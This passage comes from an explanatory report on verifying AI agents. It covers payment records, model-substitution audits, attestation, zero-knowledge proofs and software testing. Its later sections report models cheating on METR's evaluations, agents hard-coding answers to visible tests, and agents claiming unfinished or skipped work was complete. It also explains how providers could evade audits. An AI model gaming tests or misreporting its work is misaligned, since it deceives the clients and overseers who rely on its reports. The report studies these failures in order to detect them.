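Chishti and colleagues describe a design but report no experiment, so the design's effect on clients' choices is unknown. Nobody has yet settled how to describe checks in a form that software can compare, or how to measure their strength. Calculating a weighted average requires more than a ranking of checks by strength, because a ranking doesn't show whether one expert review should count as much as two automated tests or fifty. An evaluator could also claim a stricter check than it carried out. Chishti and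 colleagues suggest assigning evaluators at random and tracking their reliability, which means the evaluators need reputations too.

### What the next client learns from a completed payment

A completed ERC-8183 job shows that the named evaluator approved something and that the provider received the money. Unlike the reviews in ERC-8004, the record of a completed job comes with a real transfer. Rejected and expired jobs also stay on the ledger, so a provider can't hide them without changing its identity. But a provider can pay itself, because the sample code lets the same wallet act as client, provider and evaluator.

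The record also doesn't show whether the work was good. Sun and colleagues point out that the same entry, with the same hash and approval, could accompany a correct summary or a wrong one. To judge that, the next client would need to see the summary, the supply agreement and the agreed test of success, and the law firm has good reason to keep the first two private.

Existing feedback rarely even links to the job. Sun and colleagues read 219 feedback files for some of the first 10,000 agents registered under ERC-8004 on Ethereum. Two files included payment details that matched real transfers to the agent's wallet, but neither identified the work delivered. No file named a job in the fields the researchers searched.

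A long series of payments is more informative if the next client knows how often the evaluator makes mistakes. Let r be the provider's reliability, f the share of bad work that the evaluator accepts, and w the share of good work that it turns down. The share of jobs that end in payment is then:

a = r(1 − w) + (1 − r)f

Mittal's two providers have success rates of 92% and 55%. If the judges make mistakes on summaries as often as they did on the HelpSteer2 answers, then with Qwen3.5 9B as evaluator, the good provider would be paid for 58% of its jobs and the weak one for 45%. With Qwen3.5 2B, they would be paid for 91% and 86%. Both providers would have impressive records under the more lenient 2B judge, but they would be hard to tell apart.

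The next client can also work backwards from the payment record:

r = (a − f)/(1 − w − f)

If Qwen3.5 9B accepted half of a provider's jobs, the provider's reliability would be about 69%. With Qwen3.5 2B, the divisor is only 0.125, so each percentage point of chance variation in the payment rate changes the estimate by eight points. To measure f and w for contract summaries, someone has to give the evaluator summaries that lawyers have already checked.

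## Proving which model ran and what it computed

An agent's overall record barely changes at first when its model is replaced. Suppose the Clause Summariser got 184 of its first 200 summaries right (92%), and Example Legal Software then moves it to a cheaper model that is right 55% of the time. After 20 more summaries, 11 of them right, the overall record is still 89%. Switching to a newer and generally better model also makes the old figure unreliable, because the new model might be worse at summarising indemnities.

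Providers can cut costs in other ways that leave no obvious trace in the text. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists compressing the model's weights (storing its internal numbers with less precision), shortening the input, reducing reasoning, and reusing cached answers for similar requests. A client can look for such changes by comparing answers. It can also ask for evidence from secure hardware, a mathematical proof, or a way to have the work repeated.

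### Resellers that serve a different model

The available measurements are of companies that resell access to models, not of agents. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found 17 unofficial resellers whose services appeared in 187 academic papers. They tested eight advertised models at each of three of these resellers, sending each model a set of questions and checking which known model the answers most resembled. In 11 of the 24 tests (45.8%), the closest match was not the advertised model. At two resellers, for example, the answers sold as GPT-5's most resembled those of GLM-4-9B, a small open model.

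In a controlled trial where the true model was known, the method wrongly flagged 3% of honest services and missed 5% of substitutions. At that rate, 24 honest services would produce about one false alarm. Some mismatches also don't look like attempts to save money. One reseller appears to have served GPT-5 to customers who asked for the smaller GPT-5-mini, and two appear to have replaced Gemini 2.0 Flash with the newer 2.5 version. The three resellers can't be assumed to represent the other 14, or companies with a brand to protect.

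A service could pass this test and still perform badly. All three resellers' versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash matched the right model, but they answered only about 37% of medical exam questions correctly, compared with 83.8% for the official service. Zhang and colleagues could not establish why.

### Comparing answers statistically

Language models have habits. When asked to pick a number at random, each model tends to favour certain numbers. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, use these habits to check a reseller:

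1. The auditor writes five questions that each ask for a choice from a short list, such as letters, numbers or colours.
2. It puts each question 1,000 times to a service it trusts to run the advertised model, and records how often each option comes up.
3. It puts each question 50 times to the reseller.
4. It tests whether the two sets of frequencies differ by more than chance would explain, and combines the five results into one.

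The researchers tried this on 16 current models, which gave 240 possible substitutions. For the four models they studied most closely, the test was right more than 99.5% of the time. One audit cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents. Collecting the trusted answers cost up to 96 cents, but the auditor can reuse them.

A reseller can defeat the test by recognising the test questions and sending only those to the real model. It can also use the substitute for only some requests. Suppose the advertised model picks 7 in 60% of its replies and the substitute picks it in 20%. If the substitute answers every request, the auditor should see about 10 sevens in 50 replies instead of 30. If it answers one request in five, the auditor should see about 26, and a difference that small could easily be chance.

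Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, found the same problem with an earlier statistical test. When 20% of the replies came from a compressed version of the model, the test raised an alarm about as often as for an honest provider. They also trained programs to tell the original model's text from the compressed version's, but these were right about half the time, no better than guessing.

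Because these tests compare frequencies, they allow for a model that answers differently each time, but changes in settings are harder to allow for. In one set of trials by Miao and colleagues, a reseller served the right DeepSeek model but changed its instructions, for example to ask for answers in a particular format. The test flagged it at least 99% of the time. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) describes another audit method, which flagged 78% of substitutions and only 8% of small changes in the randomness setting. But it also flagged 61% of cases in which the same model had only switched between low and high reasoning effort.

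This is difficult for clients of agents because every agent adds its own instructions to a model, and no official copy of the Clause Summariser exists for comparison. A client could instead save the agent's answers when it first tests the agent and compare later answers with those. If the comparison detected a change, the client would not know whether the provider had changed the model or the instructions, but either is a good reason to test the agent again.

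### Attestation by secure hardware

Some processors can run a program in a protected area that the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. Nvidia offers this on recent chips for running AI models. A typical check has four steps:

1. The chip computes a hash of the software and weights it has loaded.
2. The client sends a fresh random number, so that the provider can't reuse an old reply.
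3. The chip signs the hash and the number with a key that its maker has certified.
4. The client verifies the signature and compares the hash with a published one. It then sends its contract over an encrypted connection that ends inside the protected area.

This protection adds little overhead. Cai and colleagues ran Llama 3 8B on one Nvidia H100 chip with and without it. The protected version produced 2.9% fewer tokens per second with 64 simultaneous requests and 15.4% fewer with a single request. The wait for the first word rose by 9% to 16%. Llama 3 8B is a small model, and the overhead may differ for a model spread over many chips.

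Rounding differences between computers don't matter here, because the signature covers the program, not the answer. But the client needs a meaningful hash to compare. If nobody outside the company has seen the software behind the hash, a match shows only that the software is the same as before, which is still useful for detecting unannounced changes. Cai and colleagues recommend open-source serving software and a public way to check model hashes.

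The client also has to trust that the chip's maker designed it well and protected its keys. In 2025, researchers showed that an attacker with physical access to a machine could break the protection of widely used server chips by placing inexpensive equipment between the processor and its memory. In some cases, they recovered keys used to sign attestations. Someone with such a key can sign a false statement about what is running.

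These attacks matter more here than in ordinary cloud computing. A company that rents a server mainly fears outsiders, and a guarded building keeps most of them away from the hardware. A client of the Clause Summariser wants protection from the provider itself, which may own the machine. The client would be safer if the provider rented its servers from a large data centre, but would then have to trust the data centre's operator as well as the chip's maker.

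### Zero-knowledge proofs of a model's output

A provider can also prove mathematically that a particular model produced a reply. In a zero-knowledge proof, it does so without revealing the model's weights. The main steps are as follows:

1. The provider publishes a commitment, which is a short code that fixes the weights without disclosing them.
2. It runs the model on the client's request and records the intermediate results.
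3. It expresses the whole calculation as equations between whole numbers and produces a proof that they all hold.
4. The client checks the proof against the commitment, the request and the reply.

Proof systems turn a model's equations into claims that two polynomials are equal, which the client can check without repeating the calculation. Two different polynomials of degree d can agree at no more than d points. If a provider falsely claims that they are equal, a check at one point chosen at random from a set of size q will miss the error with a probability of at most d/q. For a degree of a million and 2¹²⁴ possible points, that limit is about one in 2¹⁰⁴.

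Until recently, such proofs were practical only for fairly small models. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that zkLLM, an older system, took 388 seconds to prove one run of a 7-billion-parameter model. The paper's own method takes milliseconds but gives up the cryptographic guarantee for weaker assumptions. In November 2026, two systems brought full proofs to larger models. Anthropic released one, FlashProve, and the table's figures for it come from Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). Solberg's *Sable* (2026) describes the other.

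| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model tested | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion active per token | Qwen2.5-32B, 32 billion parameters |
| Longest text | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| Computing time, compared with running the model | 72 to 94 times | 41 to 50 times |
| Size of a proof | 19 MB for 1,024 tokens | 141 MB for 4,096 tokens |
| Time to check it | 17 seconds on 24 processor threads | 19 seconds on one processor core |
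| Hides the weights | Yes | No |

The absolute price of a proof is more informative than the two overheads, which are not directly comparable because each team measured against different serving software. Solberg puts a 4,096-token proof at 6.4 cents. The 16,384-token proof took 4.3 times as long, so it would cost about 28 cents at the same rate. That is 14% of the price of a $2 contract summary and 1.4% of a $20 one. FlashProve's limit of 1,024 tokens would cover only a page or two of the contract.

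Rounding is a serious obstacle because models normally calculate with floating-point numbers, which computers round, so the result can depend on the order of the steps. Both systems replace the model with a version that uses only whole numbers, but this version sometimes chooses different words. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that Anthropic compared 192 ordinary replies with the whole-number version's preferred words, and none matched at every position.

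Such a result is unsurprising for long replies. Solberg reports that FlashProve's first choice differs from the ordinary model's at about 7% of positions in one set of texts. If such differences were independent, a reply of 100 word pieces would match completely less than 0.1% of the time. An honest provider therefore can't produce these proofs for replies from its normal system. To offer them, it has to serve the whole-number version. That version need not be much worse, since Sable's versions of two Qwen3 models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and arithmetic.

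Song proposes keeping ordinary arithmetic and proving only randomly chosen parts of the calculation, with an allowance for rounding. If a share σ of the calculation is bad, k random checks all miss it with probability (1 − σ)ᵏ. Twenty checks would miss a calculation that is half bad about once in a million, but would miss one that is 1% bad about 82% of the time. Under the default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the work with no guarantee of being caught. The proposal is a preprint by one independent researcher. Its proof for a model of only 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds.

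Clients need to trust fewer people under this approach than under any of the others, but they still rely on software. Anthropic's team formally verified FlashProve's protocol, but not the fast program that most users would run to check proofs. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) adds that the time taken to produce a proof could leak information about the weights. Sable's proofs leak much more, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would reveal a secret model, so Sable suits models whose weights are already public.

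A commitment also isn't inherently tied to a product name. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (2026) defines such a proof as covering a declared architecture, the committed weights, an input and an output. Anyone can check the commitment for an open model by computing it from the published weights. If the weights are secret, a provider could commit to a cheaper model's weights from the start and still give a valid proof for every reply.

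### Repeating the work and settling disputes

The simplest way to check a calculation is to run it again. When two parties get different results, a dispute procedure can find out who is wrong without a judge repeating the whole job. The developers of AgentChain described one in the Ethereum Magicians thread on ERC-8004:

1. The provider puts down a deposit, does the work, and publishes its result with a code that fixes the state of the calculation.
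2. For at least 24 hours, anyone who gets a different result can challenge it by putting down a deposit too.
3. The two sides divide the disputed calculation into eight stretches and find the first one at whose end their results differ. They then divide that stretch into eight, and so on.
4. When one step remains, a smart contract carries it out. The side that was wrong loses its deposit.

The procedure works because the two sides agree on the starting point but disagree on the end, so there must be a step between them where agreement turns into disagreement. Each round divides the number of steps left to search by eight, so finding that step among N steps takes log₈ N rounds, rounded up. For 4 billion steps, log₈ N is about 10.6, so the search takes 11 rounds. The first round leaves 500 million steps, the fifth leaves about 122,000, and the eleventh leaves one.

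The client has to trust that at least one honest party will repeat the work and complain if the results differ. Each check costs at least as much as the original job, but a participant in the Ethereum Magicians discussion suggested checking only a random sample of jobs. If a provider saves 10 cents a job by using a cheaper model, and checkers repeat 5% of jobs, a penalty of more than $2 for each substitution caught makes the practice unprofitable.

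Under AgentChain's rules, an honest provider could lose its deposit over a harmless rounding difference. Cai and colleagues sent 100 requests to several commercial services and to their own copies of the same models, with every system set to choose the most likely next token. The outputs never matched exactly. To avoid wrongful penalties, both sides in AgentChain would need to compute with whole numbers or use software and hardware that always round the same way.

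Confidentiality is just as difficult, because a challenger needs the model's weights and the law firm's supply agreement to rerun the contract summary, and their owners are unlikely to share them with strangers. The 24-hour wait is also long for a $2 job. AgentChain's developers intend the procedure for valuable computations. They have tried its connection to ERC-8004 on a test network.

| Check | What the client has to trust | Extra cost | Effect of rounding differences |
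|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical comparison | The reference answers, and that the provider doesn't recognise the test | Up to about 5 cents per audit | Usually small, but changed settings cause false alarms |
| Secure hardware | The chip's maker, and anyone with physical access | About 3% to 16% in one test | None |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The checking software, and that the commitment belongs to the right model | 41 to 94 times the computing time | The provider must serve a whole-number version |
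| Repeating the work | At least one honest party that can repeat it | At least one extra run per job checked | Honest parties can get different results |

For most agents today, secure hardware seems the most practical choice because it adds little overhead and works with ordinary arithmetic. Zero-knowledge proofs are better when the provider controls the machine and the client has reason to distrust the provider.

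### Connecting a test result to today's answer

Even a perfect proof shows only that a given program ran on given inputs, so a wrong summary can come with a valid proof. The proof is more useful when combined with a test. An independent tester can ask for a proof with each of 100 test summaries, have lawyers mark the summaries, and sign a statement that the model with this commitment got 91 right. A client can then ask for a proof with its own summary. If the two commitments match, the test result applies to the model that did the client's job. If Example Legal Software has switched models, it can't produce a matching proof. At about 28 cents each, the tester's 100 proofs would add about $28 to the cost of the test, probably much less than the lawyers' fees.

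Help Net Security describes the same problem for evaluators, who otherwise can't confirm that the model they tested is the one the public gets. This arrangement also makes the provider's choice of product name less important, because a provider that commits to a poor model will receive a poor test result under that commitment.

### The model is only part of the agent

In the Ethereum Magicians discussion of ERC-8004, an AI developer objected that an agent's signed identity doesn't include the language model it uses, although the model strongly affects how the agent behaves. The reply was that services which depend on a particular model should arrange for attestation or re-execution to verify it, and that others can rely on reputation. A general standard can reasonably leave the method open, but reputation is a poor fallback here because a silent change of model makes an old reputation misleading.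 Where ERC-8004's validation registry is in use, it could hold the results of attestation or re-execution.

Even if an agent's identity specified the exact model, it would leave out much of what determines the agent's behaviour. Example Legal Software could keep the same weights but shorten the agent's instructions from "quote each clause, then summarise it" to "summarise briefly", or replace its PDF text extractor with one that drops footnotes. The agent might also remember earlier jobs, or look up a statute on a website that has since changed.

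Some proposals cover more of these parts. Song's commitment includes the weights, the hidden instructions and the rule for choosing words. Secure hardware can include the agent's code and instructions in the hash it signs. Another participant in the Ethereum Magicians thread suggests that agents publish the hash of a signed log of what they did, which would tie their actions to their registered description. The provider could still leave something out of the log.

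If the hash also covered the agent's memory, it would change after every job, and no test result would stay valid for long. It makes more sense to hash only the weights, code and instructions, and treat memory and live data as inputs. Test results then apply to the hashed part, and the client needs a separate reason to trust the inputs. Song explicitly excludes the truth of external tools' output from what the system checks, so a correct summary of an outdated statute would pass.

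### Proofs about confidential records

The best case for cryptographic proofs is that they could also verify claims about a company's confidential records. Two companies with no shared history may each need evidence that the other is unwilling to reveal. The Centre for Cryptographic Trust Infrastructure (CCTI) gives the example of a manufacturer's agent looking for a supplier. A supplier's agent claims that the supplier's components meet the specification, its carbon footprint is low and its finances are sound. The manufacturer's agent can't check these claims because the records behind them are confidential. Today the companies would hire human auditors, which CCTI considers too slow and expensive for large numbers of negotiating agents.

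CCTI wants to address this by building attestations, which would bind data to its source, and proofs, which would combine the attested data without disclosing it. For example, an electricity meter could sign its readings and a production system could sign its daily output. The supplier's agent could then prove that the electricity used per component was below the manufacturer's limit without revealing either total. A bank's signature on an account balance could support a similar proof about the supplier's finances.

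This could help a new provider with an excellent product but no public reputation. It could also help the Clause Summariser's clients, law firms that won't publish their contracts but could sign private verdicts on the summaries they receive. The provider could then prove that 184 of 200 signed verdicts were favourable without revealing the contracts or the clients' names. A prospective client would learn far more from that proof than from a list of completed payments.

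The centre hypothesises that AI agents with such proofs can reach agreements that humans, or AI agents without cryptography, would not. The centre announced itself on 9 November 2026 with a £2.4 million grant from ARIA, a British research funding agency, and its home page lists no results yet. An experiment could test the hypothesis by letting some pairs of negotiating agents use proofs while other pairs make only unsupported claims, then comparing how many good agreements each group reached and how many bad ones it avoided.

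CCTI is meant to work without trusted intermediaries, but the manufacturer will still have to trust the sources of the data. If the supplier runs half its machines on a generator that bypasses the meter, the conclusion will be false even though the readings are genuine. CCTI also calls for agents to prove their reasoning. A proof could show that a particular model wrote a particular explanation, but not that the explanation is sound or that it reflects how the model reached its answer.

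A provider could also leave unfavourable verdicts out of its proof. If it had 184 favourable verdicts and 150 unfavourable ones, it could include all the favourable ones and only 16 of the others, and still claim 92%. To prevent this, someone outside the provider would have to number every job as it began, so that the proof could show that no verdict was missing.

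## Software tasks: when passing the tests is not enough

A proof that links a test result to a particular model is only as useful as the test. Software is the easiest kind of agent work to test automatically, because a test can run the program on an example and compare the outcome with the expected one. A computer can run thousands of these tests in minutes without expert review. But studies from 2026 found tests that reject correct code, tests that pass faulty code, and agents that try to pass the tests without doing the task.

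### How much a pass is worth

Suppose 60% of an agent's results are right. Right results pass the tests 95% of the time and wrong ones pass 20% of the time. Out of 100 results, 57 right ones and 8 wrong ones pass, so a result that passes is right about 88% of the time. With the same symbols as for an evaluator (r for reliability, w for the share of right results that fail and f for the share of wrong results that pass), the chance that a passing result is right is:

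P = r(1 − w) / (r(1 − w) + (1 − r)f)

An agent can raise f by tailoring its code to the tests, for example by handling only the inputs it expects them to use. The table shows what happens if wrong results then pass 80% of the time.

| Out of 100 results | Agent ignores the tests | Agent works towards the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Right results that pass | 57 | 57 |
| Wrong results that pass | 8 | 32 |
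| Pass rate | 65% | 89% |
| Share of passing results that are right | 88% | 64% |

Working towards the tests makes an agent look much better without making it more reliable. An agent that ignores the tests and gets 80% of its results right would pass 80% of the time. A directory that ranked agents by pass rate would place it below an agent that works towards the tests and passes 89% of the time but gets only 60% of its results right.

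### OpenAI's audits of two benchmarks

SWE-bench is a widely used benchmark, or standard set of test tasks, built from real repairs to open-source software. The model gets a description of a problem and the project's code from before the fix, and writes a patch, or set of changes to the code. The benchmark then runs tests the model has not seen. In 2024, OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 tasks and kept 500 good ones as SWE-bench Verified.

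Many of those 500 were still faulty. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and OpenAI concluded that 59.4% had serious faults:

- In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests demanded a particular way of writing the solution. One set of tests failed any patch without a function called "get_annotation", a name that the description never mentioned.
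- In 18.8%, the tests checked for things the description left out. One description covered a single bug, but the tests covered three.
- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

Most of these faults cause correct work to fail. They affect about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, but OpenAI did not audit 362 of the benchmark's tasks. OpenAI chose tasks that a model often failed, so the audit was also unlikely to find tests that let wrong code pass.

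Memorised answers had the opposite effect on scores. For some tasks, every leading model that OpenAI examined could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the task description. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a setting that the description didn't ask for, and the model's reasoning showed that it had memorised the setting from the project's release notes.

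OpenAI therefore recommended another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and later audited that too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, the best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automatic filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark), while panels of five engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI then withdrew its recommendation.

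This audit found faults in both directions. Engineers most often chose "low-coverage tests", which let incomplete fixes pass, as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, while the supervised agents found this fault in only 4.1%. Using agents to audit tests is cheaper, but here they missed many cases of this fault, which matters most to a client who relies on a pass.

A model that scores 80.3% passes 587 tasks. Only 482 tasks remain after excluding those the engineers judged broken, so the model must have passed at least 105 that they judged broken. It may have guessed an unstated requirement, remembered the answer or benefited from a weak test. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

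### Would the projects accept the code?

Maintainers decide which changes an open-source project accepts. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers from three projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 AI-written patches, 265 of which had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had accepted years earlier. They were not told who had written each patch.

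The maintainers accepted 68% of the human patches, so even experts reviewing work for their own projects often disagree with an earlier decision to accept it. They accepted between a third and a half of the AI patches that had passed the tests. After METR adjusted for the 68%, maintainers would still have rejected about half of the passing AI patches. On the same adjusted scale, the models' benchmark scores were on average 24 percentage points higher than their acceptance rates.

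Some of the rejected patches did not fix the problem or broke other parts of the program. Others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. A client who needs a program once may not care about the style, but a company that has to maintain it for ten years will. Whether a patch counts as a success can therefore depend on the client, which makes any single pass rate harder to interpret.

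METR does not claim that the models could not write acceptable patches. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, while a human programmer can usually revise a patch after review. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and later models may do better.

The maintainers also reviewed patches that had failed the tests on 27 tasks, and found a valid patch for only one of those tasks. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's finding that most of the tasks it audited have tests that fail correct work. Task selection may explain much of the difference, because OpenAI deliberately audited tasks that a strong model kept failing. METR's sample was also small, and when weaker models fail, it is more often because their patches are wrong.

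### Three results for GPT-5.6 Sol

A tester also has to decide what to do when a model cheats. METR (2026) faced this problem in June when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR usually measures a model's "50% time horizon", the length of task the model has a 50% chance of completing, where length is the time a skilled person would need. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, the test had over 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day.

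METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids. In one case, an early submission by GPT-5.6 Sol contained hidden code that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, the model extracted source code that described the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software.

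| How METR counted attempts with cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Far beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Treating cheating as failure makes sense for a client who wants the work done, but the model might have been able to do some of those tasks honestly. Leaving out the attempts that involved cheating removes all the data for several long tasks, which were among the most informative. Counting them as successes mostly measures how well the model can get a passing score.

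Anyone who publishes a success rate has to decide how to count cheating. Suppose a coding agent attempts 100 tasks, solves 60 honestly, fails 20 and cheats on 20. Its success rate is 60% if cheating counts as failure, 75% if the tester excludes those tasks, and 80% if cheating counts as success. A provider could advertise any of these rates without making up numbers. The record should therefore give all the counts and explain how the tester looked for cheating, since undetected cheating still counts as success. It should also include the instructions given to the agent, because METR believes that their wording affects how often a model cheats.

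Clients benefit from knowing an agent's cheating rate as well as its success rate. Of two agents that each succeed at 60% of their tasks, one may fail the rest without cheating while the other cheats on some of them. Both need their work checked, but the one that cheats may also try to deceive the checker.

METR made the measurement under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the published account. METR reports that the review didn't change its conclusions, but cautions readers against treating the evaluation as formal oversight.

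### Unfinished work that agents report as done

Clients often have only the agent's own account of what it did. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared such accounts with the records of real sessions between programmers and coding agents. Of 435 reports, 162 (37.2%) contained at least one claim that was false or went beyond the evidence. Some of these claims were minor, such as a wrong count of files, so the figure is not a failure rate.

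Yang and colleagues also classified 339 claims that agents had withdrawn or corrected after a user objected. In 69% of them, the agent had overstated its success. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had uploaded the work to the wrong place, so the client had not received it. Resolving a disputed claim took an average of 4.3 further messages from the user and 12.7 minutes of the agent's time, although half the cases took less than six minutes.

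Agents make similar claims about work they have skipped. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, had 12 models review five collections of files with planted defects, three of them software projects. The files fitted within every model's memory, and every model could open them all. Smyth and colleagues counted a file as opened if the agent saw even one line that appeared only in that file. By this lenient standard, agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of 1,140 runs.

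| What the agent did | Runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Opened every file | 366 | 32% |
| Skipped files but claimed a complete review | 409 | 58% |
| Skipped files and didn't mention it | 213 | 42% |
| Skipped files and admitted it | 152 | 77% |

Agents that admitted skipping files missed the most defects, partly because many of their runs involved a set of mathematical proofs whose defects were hard to find. But their clients knew the review was incomplete. When agents skipped files, they hid it in 59% of runs for Claude Opus 5, the lowest rate of any model, and in up to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. Smyth and colleagues made the tasks demanding because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, so these rates should not be applied to ordinary work.

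Delegation did not solve the problem. When Smyth and colleagues required six of the models to hand parts of the review to other agents, the models generally opened more files. When they still missed some, they hid the omission in 83% to 100% of cases, depending on the model.

An agent's admission of failure is more credible than its claim of success. In *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which agents build other agents, the records contradicted nine final reports, all of which described the work as complete, and none of the 21 that described partial completion or failure. Payment on completion could make such admissions rarer, because a provider that makes one may lose its fee.

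Software can catch many false reports if it has the agent's log. Yang and colleagues built a detector on GPT-6 Astra that compares each claim with the log. It caught 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. The same model caught only 60% when simply asked to find such claims. But a client of an opaque agent does not normally receive the log, so the provider would have to share it with the client or an evaluator.

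### Research, where no test suite exists

Some work has no expected output to compare an agent's results with. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, took the central research questions from two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and credits for running experiments. The papers' authors then graded the results as they would conference submissions.

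The agents did all the engineering themselves. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. The authors still rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents started with sensible ideas but abandoned them after small, weak experiments. One agent tried a few methods without success and concluded that no method of that kind could work, which its reviewer called "a huge leap".

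Much of this work would have passed a check that the code ran and the results were reproducible. It took someone who had spent months on the question to see that the experiments did not support the conclusions. AI reviewers raised many of the same objections, and the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Since both papers were poor, the experiment can't show whether these reviewers would have recognised a good one.

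Kirgis and colleagues found no significant attempts to game the evaluation. In five cases, subagents invented or misrepresented results, but the main agent caught every one because it was instructed to double-check their work. Checks between agents can therefore catch false reports, even when they can't establish whether the research is good.

Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that AI had written them and might have preferred their own approach to the question. The researchers saw many of the same failures when they repeated one task with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software, so a fault in the original agent software is less likely to be the explanation.

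### Hidden tests, proofs and expert samples

Better checks can make passing the tests a more reliable sign that software is correct. The easiest improvement is to hide some tests from the agent. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 tasks, ranging from a small file reader to an operating system. The agents could see tests of each feature alone, while hidden tests combined the features in ways the task description required. For example, a database might pass separate tests for joining tables and grouping results but fail when a request needed both.

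The agents passed nearly all the visible tests but did much worse on the hidden ones. With Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, the gap was 43 to 48 percentage points. The gap tended to grow with program size and was smaller for stronger models. In an extreme case, an agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that just looked up memorised answers to the visible tests.

Code that passes visible tests and fails hidden ones may just contain an honest mistake, as *Countdown-Code* (2026) points out. Zhao and colleagues therefore go too far when they treat the whole difference between visible and hidden test results as a measure of gaming. The client needs to find the fault in either case, but only gaming is evidence about the agent's trustworthiness.

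In the earlier example, 57 right results and 32 wrong ones passed the visible tests. If hidden tests pass 95% of those right results and 20% of the wrong ones, about 54 right results and 6 wrong ones remain, which brings the share of passing results that are correct back to about 89%. This assumes that errors missed by the visible tests are no harder to catch than others. Somebody also has to write the hidden tests and replace them if they leak. SpecBench used an average of 93 hidden tests per task, compared with 59 visible ones.

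Hidden tests can still be too weak. SWE-bench's tests were hidden from the models, yet maintainers would have rejected many of the patches that passed. *SWE-Proof* (2026), a benchmark that adds formal proofs to SWE-bench tasks, reports that about a quarter of the patches that passed every hidden test were flawed.

A formal proof covers every input the specification allows, including those a tester would not think of. The specification states in a mathematical language what the program must do, and a proof checker confirms that the code does it. The client does not have to trust the agent that wrote the proof, because the checker rejects any proof with an error. Such proofs used to be too expensive for most software. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) reports that using AI agents to write and verify security software cut the cost by a factor of roughly 20 to 40.

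Some defects survived the proofs in that project. One encoder was correct for only one of its settings, and one agent got around a weak check and reported success. A proof checker cannot detect a mistake in the specification, as *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) explains. Writing a good specification is now a large part of the remaining work, since it takes "substantial expertise and effort", according to *AuXSpec* (2026).

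Clients can also have experts check a random sample of the results that passed. METR's maintainer study shows how much such reviews can reveal, although its maintainers reviewed every passing AI patch in the study, not a random sample. If experts find 64 correct results in a sample of 100, the true share is probably between 54% and 73%. At an assumed $50 per review, that sample would cost $5,000. Narrowing the estimate to within about five points either way would take about 350 reviews, or $17,500. A directory could spread this cost over many clients, but a single client with a $20 job could not justify it.

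Expert review takes much more effort when the work is difficult. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified required at least 828 reviews (138 tasks with six engineers each). Kirgis and colleagues could study only two papers because each took experts days to grade.

### When the specification is incomplete

Suppose a law firm asks an agent for a program that deletes client files seven years after a case closes, but forgets to mention that files under a court preservation order must be kept. The agent writes exactly what the firm asked for. The program passes the visible and hidden tests, and a formal proof confirms that it deletes every file on time, so it also deletes files that the court ordered the firm to preserve.

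*Beyond Type-checking* (2026) calls this kind of difference between what people want and what they specify the "intent-specification gap". More tests or proofs based on the same specification can't close it. An expert who compares the code only with the written request would also miss the problem, but a lawyer who thought about what the firm needs might notice it.

An incomplete description can also make a good agent look bad, as in the SWE-bench tasks whose tests check for features that the description omits. In real projects, programmers often discuss such details with the maintainers. An agent that asked the law firm about exceptions before writing code might be more useful than one with a slightly higher pass rate, but a benchmark that allows no questions would not measure this advantage.

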